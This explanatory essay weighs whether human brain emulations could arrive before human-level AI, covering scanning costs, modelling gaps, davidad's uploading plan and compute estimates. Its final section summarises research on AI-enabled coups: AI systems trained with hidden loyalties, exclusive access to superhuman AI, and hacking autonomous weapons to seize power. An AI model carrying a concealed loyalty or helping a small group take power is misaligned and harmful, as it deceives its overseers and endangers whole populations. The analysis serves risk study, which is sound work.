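Bostrom's scenario requires uploads to arrive before human-level AI. In 2002 neither was close, and it was reasonable to think either might come first. By 2026 AI was far ahead. Uploads could still come first if AI stalled for decades or governments stopped it, but researchers lack most of what they need to emulate a human brain.

### What an emulation needs

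To emulate a person, researchers need a map of the brain's wiring, data on how its cells work, a model of how those cells change with learning, and enough computing power to run the emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap.

They distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. An emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or say it had none. They also reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of an animal's neurons.

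These definitions help in judging claims that someone has uploaded an animal. Researchers have made virtual flies that walk, turn and fly much like real ones, but an ordinary artificial neural network, trained to imitate recorded movements, controls their bodies. A video of a lifelike virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Neurons recorded at once |
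|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | The whole nervous system, in several animals | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | The brain and nerve cord of one male | Roughly the top third of the brain, cell by cell |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, with 120,000 neurons | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, with 16,000 cells | About 100 from one probe |

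The male fly's nervous system is the largest that Zanichelli and colleagues list as completely mapped. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons. The mapped human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its cells when they released the map.

Cost is the main obstacle to larger brain maps. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping a mouse brain. Taking the images would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing of neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better software has since cut the main tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. Recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, but even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

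The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is more optimistic about scanning. It considers expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell brain tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can show single synapses. It estimates that scanning a human brain with optimised equipment would cost around $4 billion. This figure is speculative because nobody has yet combined the fastest microscopes with the sharpest preparation method. But dead tissue can be stored while the work continues, and nothing in physics seems to rule out a complete map of a human brain.

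### From wiring to a working mind

A wiring map may be far from enough to emulate a brain. Researchers published the first map of the worm's wiring in 1986, and they still can't emulate the animal faithfully. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a team stimulated worm neurons and measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards a chemical.

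Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If accuracy keeps improving with more data as it has so far, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Work on the fly has been more encouraging. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, led a team that built a model from more than 127,000 fly neurons and their 50 million connections. They treated every neuron as the same simple kind of unit and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. Even so, 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, were correct. But the circuits behind these behaviours are well studied and produce short, simple responses. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the chemistry that changes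 states such as hunger. According to the 2026 memo, emulating a whole fly was still out of reach.

In mice and humans, researchers also cannot record the activity of most cells in the brain. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells only to about a millimetre and a half deep. Zanichelli and colleagues think that cell-level functional data for humans "will likely remain permanently out of reach", for physical and ethical reasons. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to scans of larger brains.

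If this works, uploading doesn't require recordings of the person's neurons. But nobody could then compare the upload with the living brain cell by cell, and the same researchers warn that behaviour alone can't confirm that an emulation has the right mechanisms. Bostrom assumed the copy would be faithful, but the first project to make an upload might have no good way to check.

Most current models also leave out learning. According to the 2026 memo, an emulation without learning might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories.

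The memo suggests finding the rules of learning by growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and then preserving them and measuring what changed. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. Each batch of neurons takes one to three months to mature, regardless of funding.

Computing power is the closest of the four requirements to being met. One team has already run 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The team estimated the connections from brain scans far too coarse to show single neurons, so the run tested the computers without reproducing any particular person's brain. The memo estimates that a detailed human emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing $40,000 an hour. It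 projects that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 such emulations.

Computing power was most often the last requirement to be met in Sandberg's 2014 simulations, but brain modelling now looks more likely to come last. This changes the likely start of Bostrom's scenario, because a modelling breakthrough could arrive with little warning. At 20,000 chips per mind, however, a company with a million chips could run only 50 uploads, far fewer than the billions in some of Sandberg's simulations.

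### The order of arrival

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. The 2026 memo puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions.

By contrast, AI systems were already doing some AI research in 2026. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and people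 still chose what to research.

Experts dispute whether any existing system counts as human-level AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute used the demanding standard of AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such AI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. By that standard, uploads and human-level AI might arrive at about the same time.

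But Bostrom's scenario doesn't depend on that standard, because an AI might start improving itself while still worse than a good lawyer or doctor. The 2026 memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and says uploads are very unlikely to come first.

Efforts to speed up uploading might also speed up AI, because AI companies could use the brain's learning methods long before anyone had copied a whole person. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent progress in AI.

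### davidad's plan

In 2023 David Dalrymple, known as davidad, gave a talk on a plan he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He hoped to run AI safety researchers as fast uploads instead of slowing AI down or waiting for biological researchers to solve the problem. He discussed the plan with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, a researcher who had written about emulation, in the online dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*.

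Dalrymple argued that people react too quickly for chemicals to spread further than the tiny gap between two neurons. Everything else in fast thinking must therefore be electrical, and the voltages that matter exist only across cell membranes. If so, a scan can ignore much of the cell's interior, including the chemical marks on its DNA.

An emulation can't ignore the proteins in a neuron's membrane, because they determine how the neuron responds to a signal. Dalrymple thought there were at least dozens of kinds that differed in important ways, and put the chance that they would be an obstacle at about 70 per cent. For glia, the brain's other main type of cell, he put it at about 30 per cent. The argument from speed also applies only to fast thinking. Slower processes may still shape what a person learns, and Thiergart pointed out that glia appear to affect how synapses change.

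To identify the proteins, a project could attach fluorescent labels, wash them out and repeat with new ones. It could also try to build labels that each carry several colours, like a barcode. X-rays from a particle accelerator might scan a human brain in about a year, according to an estimate by the researcher Logan Collins, but they can distinguish very few labels.

Another participant was more worried that the project would fail to connect its experiments with its models. If a simulated brain misbehaved, the fault might be in the software, the scan, the biological data or some process nobody had thought to measure. With enough adjustable parameters, a bad model could also fit the data well. Dalrymple suggested practising on organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and check whether a model built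 from the scan reproduced the recording. He found no one trying this.

Work on the proteins has progressed since then. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 method that used repeated staining to show more than 20 of them in a single sample of mouse brain. This is close to the number Dalrymple wanted, but staining a whole brain would require methods many times faster. X-rays can now resolve single synapses, but only slowly and in small samples. The 2025 list of projects that someone could start still included recording from human neurons in a dish. Dalrymple's date depended on unlimited funding, but the field spends only tens of millions of dollars a year.

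The dialogue also covered which steps AI could speed up. AI was already tracing neurons in images and seemed likely to model their activity next. Dalrymple thought the hardest part to automate would be planning the manufacture of thousands of microscopes and maintaining them. Working out which biological process a failed model had left out would also be difficult. A sufficiently advanced AI could do all of this, but uploads would then come after human-level AI.

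### If AI comes first

The 2026 memo estimates that the first human upload would come about a year after the arrival of very capable AI that could do the research, or perhaps six months after if nearly everything worked the first time. The AI could trace neurons and design experiments almost at once, but cells would still need time to grow, and a careful project would test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain.

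An upload made in this way would have trouble getting ahead of humans or AI. The memo estimates that an hour of the upload's thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with $200 for a senior human professional. The chips that run one upload could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Those costs could fall a lot if, as some estimates suggest, the brain's useful work needs much less computing than a detailed model of its cells. But AI would be improving too, and it wouldn't have to keep the design of a human brain.

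The upload's prospects would be much better if governments agreed to stop AI development but allowed uploading. The memo gives only about a 1 per cent chance that the world coordinates on such a moratorium and uploads are also useful for safety. That would partly restore Bostrom's opening condition, since an upload could improve itself while the law held back its strongest competitors. To make the moratorium safe, governments would also have to limit the enhancement of uploads.

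Someone might also take power first and upload later. A dictator who already controlled superhuman AI could order it to copy his brain, so that old age would no longer end his rule. The upload wouldn't need to outthink anyone to gain power, but it could make an existing tyranny permanent.

### Taking power through AI

The danger that one person's values will rule the world doesn't depend on uploads. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined a more immediate version of it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Someone who seizes a state today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, who can refuse. If AI systems can do those people's jobs, a small group may no longer need their cooperation.

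Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company might openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone with access to the training process might give AI systems a loyalty that stays hidden while other people put them in charge of important work. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

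Exclusive access is the closest match to Bostrom's scenario, because in both cases one party has superhuman abilities that others lack and uses them before anyone can catch up. Shulman's project, with its millions of uploaded workers and a secret lead, would have the same advantage. Davidson and his co-authors suggest sharing powerful capabilities among several parties who can check one another. This remedy resembles the case for publishing uploading methods so that no project gets far ahead.

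Personal loyalty matches the upload case less well, because a single transcending upload doesn't need an AI to obey her. She would need loyal subordinates only if she relied on copies. Secret loyalties match least well. An upload could hide her ambitions from the project that made her, but inspectors would be looking for an ordinary human motive rather than something a programmer had planted.

The work on coups also helps explain how superior intelligence becomes power, which Bostrom left vague. He suggested that an upload might master nanotechnology. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the EA Forum, discusses a route that needs no new physical technology. Once armies depend on autonomous weapons, someone with sufficient hacking skill might simultaneously disable some and take over others. In a constitutional crisis, even a modest number of these weapons could be decisive. The post applies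 the idea to Claude Mythos, but an upload equally good at hacking could do the same.

A coup is usually smaller than the takeover Bostrom imagined. It gives someone control of one country, and other countries may be strong enough to resist. To cause the permanent loss Bostrom feared, the new ruler would then have to dominate the rest of the world and never lose control.
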